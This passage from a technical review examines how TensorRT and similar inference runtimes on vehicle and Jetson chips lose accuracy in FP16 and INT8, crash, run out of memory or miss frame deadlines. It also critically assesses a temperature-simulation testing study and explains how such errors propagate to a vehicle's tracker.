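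Overflow can also happen in the sum alone. For two scores of 10.5, each exponential is about 36,300, which fits in FP16, but their sum overflows. Both probabilities then come out as 0 instead of 0.5, and a check for NaN does not detect the error.

The standard remedy is to subtract the largest score from all scores first. This divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so the exact result stays the same:

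p(pedestrian) = e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁻¹) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73

No exponential can now exceed 1. The exponentials of very low scores may round to 0, which is harmless because the true probabilities are close to 0.

Most libraries implement softmax in this safe form, so overflow tends to start elsewhere. NVIDIA warns about operators that sum all values along an axis, and about networks without normalisation layers, in which values can grow from layer to layer. *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification* (2026) documents a case in DINOv2-L, a large image network. Values in its last blocks reached 356,409, 5.4 times the FP16 maximum, and the FP16 engine returned the same output for every image. The broken engine took 8.0 milliseconds, against 16.0 for a correct FP32 engine, so anyone comparing only speed would have preferred it.

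Detectors can also return invalid numbers at FP16. In the forum thread *The RTDETR model is used on DeepStream with FP16 precision*, a user reports NaN box coordinates from RT-DETR, a common camera detector. *FieldRT* (2026) describes an FP16 engine that built without problems but returned infinite or undefined class scores and box values on simulated scenes. The FP32 engine and PyTorch returned finite values for the same inputs.

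Mixing number formats can hide numerical errors. INT8 cannot represent NaN or infinity, so when an FP16 layer passes a NaN to an INT8 layer, the NaN becomes an ordinary integer. A NaN check at the network's output would then miss it. According to NVIDIA's *TensorRT 10.16.1* reference, the safety runtime has error flags for this conversion, but they help only if the driving software reads them.

### Scales, clipping and calibration

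NVIDIA's *Quantization Schemes* defines TensorRT's INT8 conversion in two lines, where x is the original value, s the scale, q the stored integer and x′ the value that the integer represents:

q = round(clip(x / s, −128, 127))

x′ = q × s

Clipping replaces values outside the range with the nearest limit, and rounding takes values halfway between two integers to the even one. Developers set the scale from the ranges they record during calibration. The simplest rule, min-max calibration, divides the largest absolute value by 127.

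Suppose the largest value during calibration was 6, so the scale is 6/127, or about 0.047. A value of 1 becomes the integer 21 and comes back as 0.99. A value of 9 during driving would need the integer 190, so it is clipped to 127 and comes back as 6. A value of 0.02 is less than half a step, so it becomes 0.

Raising the scale reduces clipping but makes rounding worse. If the calibration data had contained a single stray value of 60, the step would be 0.47 and everything below about 0.24 would become 0. LiDAR data are prone to such outliers. In *Mixed Precision PointPillars for Efficient 3D Object Detection with TensorRT* (Fuengfusin, Yoneda and Suganuma, 2026), the LiDAR detector PointPillars scored 21.85 points higher when calibrated on six frames than on 4,096, because the larger set contained more extreme values.

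This seems to contradict NVIDIA's *Improving Model Accuracy*, which suggests recalibrating with more representative data when INT8 accuracy is poor. The min-max rule probably explains the difference, because it lets one outlier set the scale for all the other values. Rules that discount outliers should benefit from more data. Using six frames is an easy way to avoid the problem, but the result then depends on which six the developer picks.

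TensorRT also uses a single scale for each tensor of intermediate values, which causes errors when a tensor mixes different kinds of quantity. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) reports an INT8 detector that found no cucumbers because its output tensor held both box coordinates and scores. If coordinates run up to 640 pixels, for example, one step is about 5, and every score between 0 and 1 rounds to 0. The paper concludes that no choice of calibration data can fix this. RT-DETR and some recent versions of YOLO, another family of camera detectors, also combine coordinates and scores in one output tensor.

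A similar conflict probably explains why the first layer of PointPillars is so sensitive. On the KITTI driving dataset, this layer's inputs include each LiDAR point's position, up to about 69 metres ahead, and its offset from the centre of its grid cell, at most 8 centimetres forwards or sideways. If the 69-metre range sets the scale, one quantization step is 54 centimetres, so all of these offsets round to 0. Fuengfusin and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by switching only this layer back to FP16.

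### Expected loss or defect

A loss of accuracy is expected if any correct implementation of the same format would show it, and a defect if the runtime breaks the format's rules, for example by using the wrong scale. Developers can reduce an expected loss by keeping sensitive layers in a higher precision, retraining the network or recalibrating it, but a defect requires a workaround or a new version of the runtime.

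NVIDIA's debugging guide *work with reduced precision* suggests running the same FP16 model in ONNX Runtime. If accuracy is poor there too, the model probably does not suit FP16. If accuracy is good, TensorRT may be at fault. By this standard, the cause of the *FieldRT* failure is still unclear, because the comparison with FP32 shows that something went wrong in FP16 but not whether the network overflowed or a kernel was faulty. The bird study has stronger evidence of overflow, because it measured values far beyond the FP16 limit.

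*Which Depth Estimator for Jetson AGX Orin?* (2026) compares TensorRT engines with PyTorch on networks that estimate distance from camera images. The FP16 engines for several versions of Depth Anything V2 differed from PyTorch by 0.10 to 0.25%, but the smallest version differed by 17.5% at full resolution. For another network the gap was 1.3 to 3.3%, probably because rounding errors built up over repeated refinement steps. Two further networks gave wrong results because of faults in TensorRT 10.3's merged kernels. ONNX Runtime matched PyTorch to within 0.002% on these two networks. Marking every intermediate tensor as an output, which stops TensorRT from merging operators, corrected the engines. For one of the faults, rewriting the attention formula in an equivalent form also produced a correct engine.

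Changing the runtime version is another useful test. In the forum thread *The effect is very poor when converted to trt*, a user's PointPillars engine performed worse in FP16 than in FP32, and the problem went away with TensorRT 8.6.1. The network and the format stayed the same, so the older version was probably at fault. A user in *BEVFusion for TensorRT 8.4* got no objects from a combined camera and LiDAR detector with version 8.4 and 22 with version 8.5. That also looks like a defect, though it may be unrelated to precision.

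Other cases are harder to classify. In *Different FP16 inference behavior on four GPUs*, a user found that one network kept its accuracy in FP16 on two GPU models and lost much of it on two others, while FP32 worked on all four. The GPUs that lost accuracy may have had faulty kernels, or the other two may have kept more bits in their intermediate sums. In either case, FP16 accuracy measured on a development GPU may not hold on the GPU in the vehicle.

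Small INT8 differences are the weakest evidence of a bug, because correct implementations also disagree. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran one INT8 image classifier, with identical scales, on several processors. On 1,000 images, predictions matched exactly when two processors used the same integer kernel, even on different boards. With different kernels, only 958 to 965 predictions matched. For instance, TensorRT on a Jetson's GPU disagreed with ONNX Runtime on the same Jetson's CPU for 39 images. In FP32, every pair Shin measured agreed on all 1,000. The kernels sum products exactly in 32-bit integers but round differently when they scale the sum back to 8 bits. When a vehicle runs a network on two different processors and compares the answers, an occasional disagreement therefore does not necessarily mean that either is broken.

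### Precision defects on record

The clearest defect in automotive software appears in NVIDIA's notes for version 8.6.10 of TensorRT for DRIVE OS. NVIDIA warned that INT8 accuracy was about 5% lower in the safety runtime than in the standard runtime for some image classifiers, including ResNet, and gave no workaround. Both runtimes used INT8, so the format does not explain the gap, and a developer who had measured accuracy only in the standard runtime would have missed it. NVIDIA fixed the problem in version 8.6.11, along with a resize operator that gave inconsistent results in the safety runtime under certain settings.

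Fixing an accuracy problem can also slow a network down. According to the same notes, a necessary accuracy fix makes 3D-UNet, a network for volumetric images, up to 7% slower in INT8 on Orin, and NVIDIA does not plan to recover the speed.

NVIDIA's TensorRT release notes for desktops and servers contain more examples. According to the *TensorRT 10.14.1 Release Notes*, TensorRT does not clip FP32 weights that are too large for FP16 on recent Blackwell GPUs, so the weights can become infinity. NVIDIA lists this as a limitation and asks users to change the weights. The same notes describe an accuracy error on the DLA, a separate accelerator on chips such as Orin, when it combines tensors of certain different shapes. The *TensorRT 11.1.0 Release Notes* list that error as fixed but add an open issue in which some image-generating networks with 4-bit numbers return only NaN. The *TensorRT 10.12.0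 Release Notes* describe a language network whose FP16 outputs changed with batch size on two GPU models.

Shin submitted a ResNet-50 classifier, already quantised to INT8, to Qualcomm's compiler for an accelerator that the company also sells for cars. The model compiled and ran without reporting an error, but the accelerator ignored the supplied quantisation scales. Its accuracy was 0.005, compared with 0.753 for the same file on an ordinary processor. When Qualcomm's own tool quantised the model, accuracy on the accelerator was 0.735. A compiler from another chip maker, DEEPX, refused to build the same kind of file, which is much safer than running it with the wrong scales.

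Zou and colleagues tested PaddleInference, and their bug categories include precision errors. Autoware's *tensorrt bevdet*, a camera detector, lets users choose FP16 or FP32 in a settings file, so a small edit can invalidate an earlier accuracy measurement.

### Measured losses in driving detectors

Fuengfusin and colleagues published the most complete set of measurements, for PointPillars on KITTI. They report average precision, which summarises how many objects a detector finds and how many false alarms it raises as the score threshold moves from strict to lenient, with 100 as a perfect score. The table gives results for TensorRT engines on KITTI's "moderate" difficulty level. "Retrained" means the developers trained the model further while simulating INT8 rounding.

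| Engine | Cars | Cyclists | Pedestrians | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 78.49 | 64.89 | 50.55 | 64.64 |
| FP16 | 78.49 | 64.71 | 50.53 | 64.58 |
| INT8 | 37.00 | 0.64 | 1.71 | 13.12 |
| INT8, retrained | 72.32 | 56.82 | 45.58 | 58.24 |
| INT8, first layer in FP16 | 75.41 | 61.45 | 47.43 | 61.43 |
| INT8, four layers in FP16, retrained | 78.96 | 65.16 | 46.70 | 63.60 |
| INT8, five layers in FP16, retrained | 78.61 | 63.15 | 50.12 | 63.96 |

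FP16 barely reduced accuracy and cut the time per frame on a Jetson Orin from 32.9 to 18.3 milliseconds. Plain INT8 took 14.8 milliseconds but missed nearly all cyclists and pedestrians. Keeping the first layer in FP16 and using INT8 for the rest was far more accurate than plain INT8 and slightly faster, at 14.0 milliseconds.

Camera detectors built on transformers also do badly in plain INT8. PETR combines images from several cameras to predict three-dimensional boxes. On nuScenes, a large driving dataset, *FQ-PETR* (2025) reports that standard INT8 quantisation cut PETR's average precision by a mean of 58.2% and a broader score, which also counts errors in position, size and speed, by 36.9%. Much of the loss came from the part of the network that encodes where in space each camera pixel points. In the paper's later version, quantising only this part reduced average precision by up to 11.97%,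 against 1.42% with a redesigned encoding.

Losses this large are unlikely to reach the road, since any accuracy test would expose them. Losses of one or two points are harder to decide on, because a developer may accept them for more speed. Reduced precision does not always increase speed, however. In the traffic-sign study *Beyond Benchmarks*, the FP16 engine was no faster than TensorRT's FP32 engine because preparing the image crops on the CPU had become the bottleneck.

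### What an average score can hide

The four-layer version in the table has a mean score of 63.60, about one point below FP32. Scores for cars and cyclists improved slightly, but the pedestrian score fell by nearly four points. A developer who looked only at the mean would see a speed-up with little loss of accuracy. They would also see little reason to prefer the five-layer version, which avoids most of the pedestrian loss but has a mean only 0.36 points higher.

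Losses at long range can be even harder to notice. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, 50 of them more than 60 metres away. The FP32 engine finds 900, including 40 of the distant ones. The INT8 engine misses 20 of those 40 but finds 20 more nearby. The total is still 900, but the share of distant pedestrians found falls from 80% to 40%. Gains and losses cancelled in a similar way in Shin's comparison of kernels, where about 4% of predictions changed while overall accuracy held steady.

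Reduced precision is likely to degrade detection of small and distant objects first. These objects cover few pixels or LiDAR points and often produce weak signals inside the network, and INT8 rounds weak signals to zero but keeps strong ones. Shin tested DETR, a transformer detector, on everyday photographs and found that INT8 lowered its average precision by 42.9% overall, but by 77 to 85% for small objects.

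Average precision can also miss a change in the scores themselves, because it depends on the order of the detector's scores, not their exact values. If quantisation lowered every score by a fifth, average precision would stay the same. But a pedestrian's score of 0.35 would drop to 0.28, and a decoder with a threshold of 0.3 would discard the box. *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026), a study of small detectors for pedestrians and cyclists, notes that earlier research had not established whether well-calibrated confidence scores, learned from a larger network, survive INT8 quantisation.

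NVIDIA (2026) lists a known issue in its July notes for TensorRT 11.0.1 on DRIVE OS. In some detectors, part of the output can fall below 0.95 on cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers agree, where 1 is a perfect match. When candidates have nearly equal scores, tiny numerical differences change which ones the network selects. The most confident detections remain correct, and NVIDIA advises developers to check those, or the accuracy of the whole application, as well as the full output. This is sensible for most purposes, but a distant pedestrian may well be among the less confident detections, so developers also need to compare the boxes near the threshold.

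The test data can also hide losses in accuracy. KITTI's moderate level ignores objects less than 25 pixels high in the camera image, which for an adult pedestrian means anyone beyond roughly 50 metres. The figures in the table therefore don't measure how well pedestrians are detected beyond that distance. Small test sets add noise. Shin found that a subset of 1,000 images overstated classifiers' accuracy by an average of 9.77 points compared with the full 50,000, and in three cases reversed whether quantisation appeared to help or hurt. A test set with only a few dozen distant pedestrians is unlikely to show whether an INT8 engine detects them as well as the original.

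## Crashes, memory exhaustion and missed deadlines

Besides losing accuracy in INT8, an engine can fail to return a result, or return a correct one too late for the vehicle to use. These failures often come from the engine's memory needs, the software around it, the size of its input or the speed of the chip, rather than from the network's arithmetic.

### Running out of memory

According to NVIDIA, some TensorRT kernels keep a block of GPU memory for as long as the execution context exists, in addition to the memory for weights, intermediate results and scratch data. A vehicle usually runs several networks on one GPU, so a network that fits easily on a developer's workstation may not get the memory it needs in the car.

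Networks that never run at the same time can share their working memory. If three networks need 600, 400 and 300 megabytes, separate blocks take 1,300 megabytes, while one shared block takes 600. The program that calls the runtime has to guarantee that the networks never run at the same time. If a later software change lets two of them run together, each can silently overwrite the other's intermediate results.

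Fragmentation can make an allocation fail even when enough memory is free in total. Suppose a program fills a 1,000-megabyte pool with ten 100-megabyte blocks and then frees every second one. Half the pool is now free, but a request for a single 200-megabyte block fails. NVIDIA suggests that programs reserve memory in advance and divide it up themselves, with a hard limit for each process.

Building an engine in the car takes more memory than running it. By default, the builder may use all of the GPU's memory for scratch data while it times kernels. Developers can set a lower limit, but the builder then skips kernels that need more and may choose a slower one, so a low limit can cause a late result. On some platforms, the operating system grants the memory, then kills the process when memory runs low. NVIDIA also warns that some large ONNX networks need much more CPU memory to build in TensorRT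 11.1 than in 11.0.

Memory crashes also occur outside vehicle runtimes. *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Heuristic Guidance Based on Multiple Model Measurements* (2025) reports 11 crashes from failed memory allocation in tests of the training frameworks TensorFlow, PyTorch and MindSpore. In the Scalpel tests, Zou and colleagues list limited memory as one cause of crashes in PaddleInference.

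### Errors that spread between networks

A program queues work on the GPU and continues without waiting, so an error code may come back much later, possibly from a call that belongs to a different network. An engineer reading the log may then investigate the wrong network first.

Some errors are also "sticky". After such an error, every later call to the same GPU from the same process fails until the process restarts or the GPU resets. Catching the error does not clear it. If the LiDAR and camera detectors share a process, a sticky error in one stops both. Running each network in its own process limits the damage, but a restarted process must reload its engines before perception resumes.

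### Engines that do not load

An engine depends on the TensorRT library, CUDA (NVIDIA's software for general computing on GPUs) and the GPU driver. If the driver is too old for the CUDA library, the program usually fails at its first GPU call. When a program loads an engine, TensorRT checks the version number recorded in the file, including the build number, according to NVIDIA's *Advanced Topics*.

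An engine built for another chip fails at the same point, but the error message can be confusing. In *Tensor rt confused about version*, iviti describes building an engine on a PC and loading it on a Jetson Xavier, an older embedded computer. The runtime rejected it with the error "expecting compute 7.2 got compute 7.5". iviti had TensorRT 6 on both machines and mistook the numbers, which identify GPU generations, for TensorRT versions. In *The engine plan file is generated on an incompatible device*, another user had CUDA 12 on both computers and got the same kind of error because the GPUs differed.

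TensorRT 8.6 and later can build engines that work on several GPU models, though these may run more slowly. Newer versions can also run some older engines. NVIDIA's *Engine Compatibility* gives an example in which a program using TensorRT 10 loads an engine built with version 8.6 and also needs a small runtime library from 8.6. If a vehicle update leaves out that library, the engine will not load. These failures normally occur at start-up, when the car is parked.

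Variable input sizes can cause a failure during driving. The developer gives the builder a minimum and maximum for each dimension that can change, and the engine accepts only inputs within that range. A LiDAR network limited to 60,000 occupied cells, as TransFusion is, may run for months before a frame exceeds the limit. The call then fails unless the surrounding program discards the extra cells. Such frames come from dense scenes, where losing perception is particularly dangerous.

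### The time budget of a frame

A LiDAR that turns ten times a second delivers a frame every 100 milliseconds. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) uses this interval as the implicit deadline for the path from the LiDAR sensors to the collision estimator in a simulated version of Autoware. Neural networks get only part of that time. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) measured Autoware on a real vehicle and found that passing messages between programs within perception took about as long as detection and tracking.

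A single late network can delay several frames. Suppose the GPU runs a 60-millisecond detector and then a 25-millisecond network that needs the detector's result. Together they take 85 milliseconds and leave 15 spare. In the table, where all times are in milliseconds, the detector stalls once and takes 130 on the first frame.

| Frame | Arrives | Detector starts | Detector finishes | Second network finishes | Age of the result |
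|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 130 | 155 | 155 |
| 2 | 100 | 155 | 215 | 240 | 140 |
| 3 | 200 | 240 | 300 | 325 | 125 |
| 4 | 300 | 325 | 385 | 410 | 110 |
| 5 | 400 | 410 | 470 | 495 | 95 |

The detector was slow only once, but four frames missed the 100-millisecond deadline, because each later frame recovers only the 15 spare milliseconds.

If frames arrive every 100 milliseconds and each takes 110 milliseconds to process, a program that processes them all in order falls 10 milliseconds further behind with each frame. After 100 frames it is working on data about a second old, and a car travelling at 15 metres per second has moved 15 metres in that time. Apollo avoids this backlog by taking only the newest waiting frame and dropping the others (Pham, Costa and colleagues, *ADPerf*, 2025). *IndoorBEV* (2026), a LiDAR system for indoor robots, uses a similar rule, which would drop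 about one frame in eleven in this example.

Pham and colleagues measured Apollo 7 and Autoware on a desktop computer with an RTX 3090 graphics card. In Apollo, LiDAR detection took 116 milliseconds on average, camera detection took 8 and sensor fusion took 4. The recordings supplied 20 LiDAR frames a second, twice Apollo's usual rate, and Apollo dropped 52.7% of them. Its fusion step waits for the LiDAR result, so slow LiDAR detection also delays camera detections that are ready. Autoware's detection pipeline took 128 milliseconds in simulation but dropped only 6.8% of frames, probably because its stages overlap, so it can start a new frame before finishing the previous one.

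In the same study, Pham and colleagues slowed detectors by adding fewer than 670 LiDAR points around the obstacles in recorded scenes, or by adding or moving obstacles. Average latency rose by up to 11.5 milliseconds, and the share of dropped frames rose by 9%. The extra points produce more candidate boxes, so removing duplicate boxes takes longer. They ran these tests in a PyTorch toolkit, so the slowdown comes from the detectors and their post-processing, not from a bug in TensorRT or PaddleInference.

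Timing only the inference engine can hide missed deadlines. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a large driving model, DriveVA, with a deadline of 1.2 seconds per plan. The model's median inference time met the deadline while the vehicle was parked. On the test loop, the median time from sensor to plan was 1.50 seconds, and two controllers each missed the deadline in a fifth of their control steps.

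Other programs can also delay a network. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026), a loop running one TensorRT network had occasional long delays when other programs loaded the CPU, even though the loop had a CPU core to itself. The delays disappeared when the GPU ran the loop without waiting for the CPU to launch each step. GPU tasks can also delay each other. In *UrgenGo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran 11 chains of GPU tasks on a self-driving bus. Giving urgent tasks priority cut the share of missed deadlines by 61% compared with the best existing GPU scheduler. NVIDIA's DRIVE OS 7 offers high, medium and low GPU priorities.

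In the worst case, a kernel runs so long that the GPU driver kills it. The next GPU call then returns an error, so the missed deadline becomes a software crash. Desktop drivers often allow a kernel a few seconds, to keep the screen from freezing.

### Tests with a simulated hot GPU

A chip that gets too hot usually lowers its clock speed to produce less heat. This thermal throttling slows every network on the chip. In *GPU Temperature Simulation-Based Testing for In-Vehicle Deep Learning Frameworks*, Zou, Zhai and colleagues (2025) investigated whether temperature changes also cause crashes and wrong results in PaddleInference and TensorRT. Their tool, ThermalGuardian, generates test networks, changes the GPU's clock as though the chip were warming or cooling, and compares the runtime's output with the training framework's.

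ThermalGuardian starts with the perception networks in Apollo and Autoware and uses input from the KITTI and nuScenes driving datasets. In each round it draws a tenth of its networks at random, picks the one with the highest score and changes it with one of eight mutation rules:

| Rules | Type of operator | Change to the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Heavy computation | Insert a convolution that uses an optimised matrix routine, or insert a matrix multiplication |
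| 3, 4 | High or mixed precision | Replace an operator with an equivalent in higher precision, such as FP32 for INT8, or in mixed precision |
| 5, 6, 7 | Time series | Insert one of three recurrent layers (RNN, LSTM or GRU), which carry information from one time step to the next |
| 8 | Other | Insert, remove or replace an operator at random |

Rules that have led to higher scores are more likely to be chosen again. A network that triggers no bug scores the average difference between the two outputs, while one that triggers a crash or a NaN scores the mean of its input data. That is an odd choice, because the input's mean is unrelated to how useful the network was for finding bugs.

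The simulated temperature follows Newton's law of cooling:

T(t) = T_env + (T_start − T_env) × e^(−kt)

T_start is the starting temperature, T_env the temperature the chip approaches, t the time in seconds and k a cooling coefficient, which Zou and colleagues set to 0.015 for their graphics card. A chip that starts at −40°C and approaches 90°C would reach 37°C after one minute and 89°C after five. Newton's law describes an object with no heat source of its own, and T_env is normally the temperature of the surroundings. A working GPU produces heat, so T_env makes sense here only as the temperature at which heating and cooling balance.

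A second formula converts temperature into clock speed. With the values for the RTX 4090D, it is:

f = f_base × (1 − 0.15 × (T − 40) / 50) at 40°C and above

f = f_base × (1 + 0.05 × (40 − T) / 80) below 40°C

At 90°C the clock falls to 85% of its base speed. A task that takes 80 milliseconds at base speed then takes about 94 milliseconds (80 / 0.85) if its duration depends only on the speed of computation. The spare time in a 100-millisecond frame shrinks from 20 milliseconds to about 6. A task that mostly waits for memory would slow down less.

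The team ran the tool for 24 hours on a desktop computer with an RTX 4090D, spending four hours on each of six scenarios. They counted a crash only if the same network ran successfully in the training framework, and a "heavy inconsistency" only if the outputs differed by more than 0.15 on average. The clock speeds in the table come from the formula.

| Scenario | Simulated temperature | Clock, % of base | Crashes | NaN bugs | Heavy inconsistencies |
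|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Heavy work in the cold | −40 to 90°C | 105 to 85 | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| 2. Normal work in the cold | −40 to 40°C | 105 to 100 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 3. Heavy work at normal temperature | 40 to 90°C | 100 to 85 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 4. Cooling in the cold after heavy work | 90 to −40°C | 85 to 105 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| 5. Cooling in the cold after normal work | 40 to −40°C | 100 to 105 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
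| 6. Cooling to normal after heavy work | 90 to 40°C | 85 to 100 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Total without duplicates | | | 18 | 3 | 15 |

Developers have confirmed 15 of the bugs (12 crashes and all three NaN bugs). Three older tools for testing training frameworks found fewer bugs in the same time on the same computer. LEMON found none, Muffin found two crashes and two inconsistencies, and Gandalf found three crashes. Zou and colleagues also describe their tool as seven times faster than Gandalf, but this restates the bug counts, since they divided 24 hours by the number of bugs each tool found (21 and 3).

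The threshold for inconsistencies is high, so a detector could miss a pedestrian without the error being counted. If a detector returned 500 scores and one fell from 0.9 to 0, the average difference would be only 0.0018.

Two researchers determined the causes from the logs, and senior developers settled disagreements. They attributed 11 bugs to temperature. Of these, two came from delays. In TensorRT, the system killed a slow recurrent kernel after a timeout, and in PaddleInference, the GPU stopped responding while its driver was starting. Three came from supposed irregularities in the clock signal, three were the NaN bugs, and three were failed memory allocations that the team blamed on fragmentation.

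The other ten bugs were crashes that the team considered unrelated to temperature. Four involved unsupported functions or invalid memory access. Five involved tensor shapes. In three of these, a recurrent layer in PaddleInference did not accept variable input sizes, and in a fourth, adding such a layer made other PaddleInference operators lose their support for variable sizes. The tenth bug, a failure while setting up TensorRT, remains unexplained.

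### Does temperature explain these bugs?

The team set the clock speed in software and did not heat or cool any chip, so the experiment can show the effects of clock changes but not the effects of heat on the transistors. The cold scenarios may also be unrealistic. In the forum thread *Power-On Feasibility of Jetson Orin NX at –40°C Ambient Temperature*, one respondent wrote that this module will not start at −40°C, and the chip's rated range begins at −25°C.

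Zou and colleagues' explanation of the NaN bugs is doubtful. They argue that a slower clock prevents the chip from finishing the carries in an addition within one clock cycle, but a slower clock makes each cycle longer. A cycle lasts 0.40 nanoseconds at 2.5 gigahertz and 0.47 at 85% of that speed, so the carries have more time. An addition can fail this way if the clock is too fast for the voltage, for example because the voltage fell too far when the clock slowed. Chips normally coordinate the two. Jetson Orin's hardware adjusts CPU voltage and clock speed together, according to NVIDIA's *Jetson Orin NX Series and Jetson AGX Orin Series*. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of heat-related attacks, mentions attackers who deliberately cause faults through these controls, so such errors are possible. The ThermalGuardian paper gives no voltage measurements to show that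 they occurred here.

The results by scenario also fit this explanation poorly. In scenario 2 the clock never fell below its base speed, yet the team found one of the NaN bugs there. The two scenarios that stayed at 40°C or below produced 10 crashes, and the two that stayed at 40°C or above produced 11, including duplicates. Overflow or a faulty kernel would be a simpler explanation for the NaNs.

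Some of the paper's other explanations have similar problems. It suggests that a slow clock stops a convolution from converging, but a convolution is a fixed sequence of sums, so a slow clock delays the result without changing it. It also suggests that clock irregularities disturb the "gates" of an LSTM layer, but those gates are ordinary multiplications, and each step waits for the previous one to finish. A timeout is plausible because a slower clock makes kernels run longer, but a 15% reduction would cause one only if the kernel already used at least 85% of the time limit at normal speed.

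The team also ran the tool with parts switched off. With the mutation rules but no temperature simulation, it found two crashes, no NaN bugs and three inconsistencies. With the simulation but only the general mutation rule, it found 12 crashes, two NaN bugs and ten inconsistencies. With neither, it found two crashes and two inconsistencies. If ten crashes had nothing to do with temperature, the first of these runs should have found about ten, not two.

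Chance may explain part of the gap, since the paper reports one run of each version and the tool chooses networks partly at random. Early discoveries also influence which networks it tries next. Or some of the ten bugs may depend on clock changes after all. The simulation clearly affected the number of bugs found, but the reason is unclear. Replaying each failing network several times at base speed and at a fixed 85% would help explain the difference. The paper does say that the networks with memory failures ran without error at a stable temperature.

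The paper lists TensorRT 8.5.3 alongside CUDA 12.4 on the test computer, but TensorRT did not support CUDA 12 until version 8.6. If the two ran together, this mismatch may also explain some of the failures. The developers' confirmations show that 15 bugs are real, but not that temperature caused them.

### Throttling on real chips

Experiments on real hardware support the simpler claim that heat makes networks slower. In *ThermE*, Lu, Wang and Liu (2026) put a Jetson AGX Orin in a chamber at 48°C and ran a language model continuously for 150 minutes. The clocks stayed at full speed until the chip reached about 98°C, after 22 minutes. GPU speed then fell by 6.7%, CPU speed fell by 3.5% about a minute and a half later, and more reductions followed. From minute 45 onwards, the model took 2.43 times as long as its earlier average to produce the first word of an answer, and 1.11 times as long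 to produce each later word. The clocks recovered only after a restart.

In ThermalGuardian's formula, the clock starts slowing at 40°C, a much lower temperature than on this Orin. The formula may also understate the worst slowdown, since Lu and colleagues note that the Jetson can cut its clock speeds by up to 50%. At half speed, the 80-millisecond detector would take 160 milliseconds.

*Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (Roy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulates a robot in a sealed enclosure. When the robot always ran its largest camera detector, the longest period without an on-time detection was 12.5 seconds at an air temperature of 45°C and 91 seconds at 55°C. The deadline was strict, and the detector missed it about half the time even on a cool chip. The researchers chose the thermal values themselves, and the one real computer they tested, a laptop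 with a fan, never throttled. They also cite a test of an AGX Orin in an outdoor enclosure set to 40°C. The Orin throttled under a synthetic stress test but not when running a YOLOv8 detector, which used about half the power.

Cooling and workload matter as much as the weather. In *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), a Jetson running models that combine images and text stayed at or below 65°C, while a Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer, began to throttle after 14 to 17 minutes and lost about 24% of its speed. In *Lotus* (2024), a controller that manages temperature and clock speed together cut one detector's latency on a small Jetson Orin Nano by 30.8% compared with the default settings. On the older Jetson TX2, Ahmadi and colleagues (2023) found that ambient temperature changed running time by up to 5% and power use by about 20% on average.

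ThermalGuardian cites *Impact of Thermal Throttling on Long-Term Visual Inference* (2020) as evidence that temperature affects these frameworks. In the 2020 paper's outdoor tests, throughput varied by up to 27.7% as the ambient temperature changed. The tests ran neural networks on a CPU without active cooling, so they are weak evidence that temperature causes wrong values on a vehicle's GPU.

Power limits can also slow a chip. In *Jetson AGX Orin "System Throttled due to overcurrent" while running TensorRT*, a user reports overcurrent warnings when running large networks in the highest power mode. Limiting the board to 50 watts stopped the warnings but nearly halved the speed. In *Jetson Thor CPU permanently throttled to 242 MHz after OC3 event*, another user found a CPU stuck at a quarter of the requested speed at only 37°C, while one system reading still showed full speed. Benchmarks often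 exclude such effects. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026), for example, fixed the GPU clocks on both Jetson computers it tested, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show the delay on a hot day.

Automotive computers may respond to heat differently from the Jetson. In *DRIVE AGX Thermal Specifications?*, an NVIDIA employee said that the DRIVE AGX vehicle platform does not throttle in stages as a Jetson does, and relies on thermal shutdown to protect the hardware. That answer concerned the older Xavier generation, but NVIDIA's *Thermal Management*, updated in August 2026, also states that safety builds of DRIVE OS do not support hardware-based thermal throttling. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* argues that vehicle platforms cannot simply disable such mechanisms, because the chip could be damaged. Other makers do recommend lowering the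 clock speed. Texas Instruments' *CPU Cooling Using Dynamic Frequency Scaling In Linux* (2025) describes how software can reduce CPU speed as temperature rises, including in driver-assistance computers.

A fixed clock makes a network's timing more predictable, but it leaves the vehicle dependent on its cooling. Another developer in the DRIVE AGX thread worried about a fan failing on the road and wanted to stop the driving software safely before the computer shut down. According to NVIDIA's *Thermal Shutdown*, the normal DRIVE OS configuration on the newer Orin and Thor chips only notifies a separate hardware safety manager when the chip overheats, and does not shut the chip down automatically.

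## What the vehicle does when the runtime fails

A runtime failure is dangerous only if it changes how the vehicle steers, accelerates or brakes. Several programs process the network's output before it reaches the brakes, and each can hide an error, pass it on or make it worse. They usually remove an error that lasts one frame, but one that recurs in every frame, as errors from software bugs often do, may reach the brakes unchanged.

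### From the network's output to the brakes

The tracker matches each box from the decoder to an object it already follows. For each object the tracker stores a position and a speed, and from these it predicts where the object should be now. It then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new measurement:

new position = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the measurements are noisy.

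If the runtime loses a car for one frame, the tracker relies on its prediction, which works well for a short time. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² while the tracker assumes a constant speed, the prediction is off by 2 centimetres after 0.1 seconds, 2 metres after one second and 18 metres after three. Trackers therefore delete an object after a set number of missed frames. If a silent error hides a pedestrian in every frame, the tracker never starts a track for them.

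A late result describes the road as it was when the sensor recorded it. The tracker can correct for the delay if the result includes the recording time. If the program stamps the result with its completion time instead, a delay of 155 milliseconds makes a car approaching at 15 metres per second appear 2.3 metres too far away.

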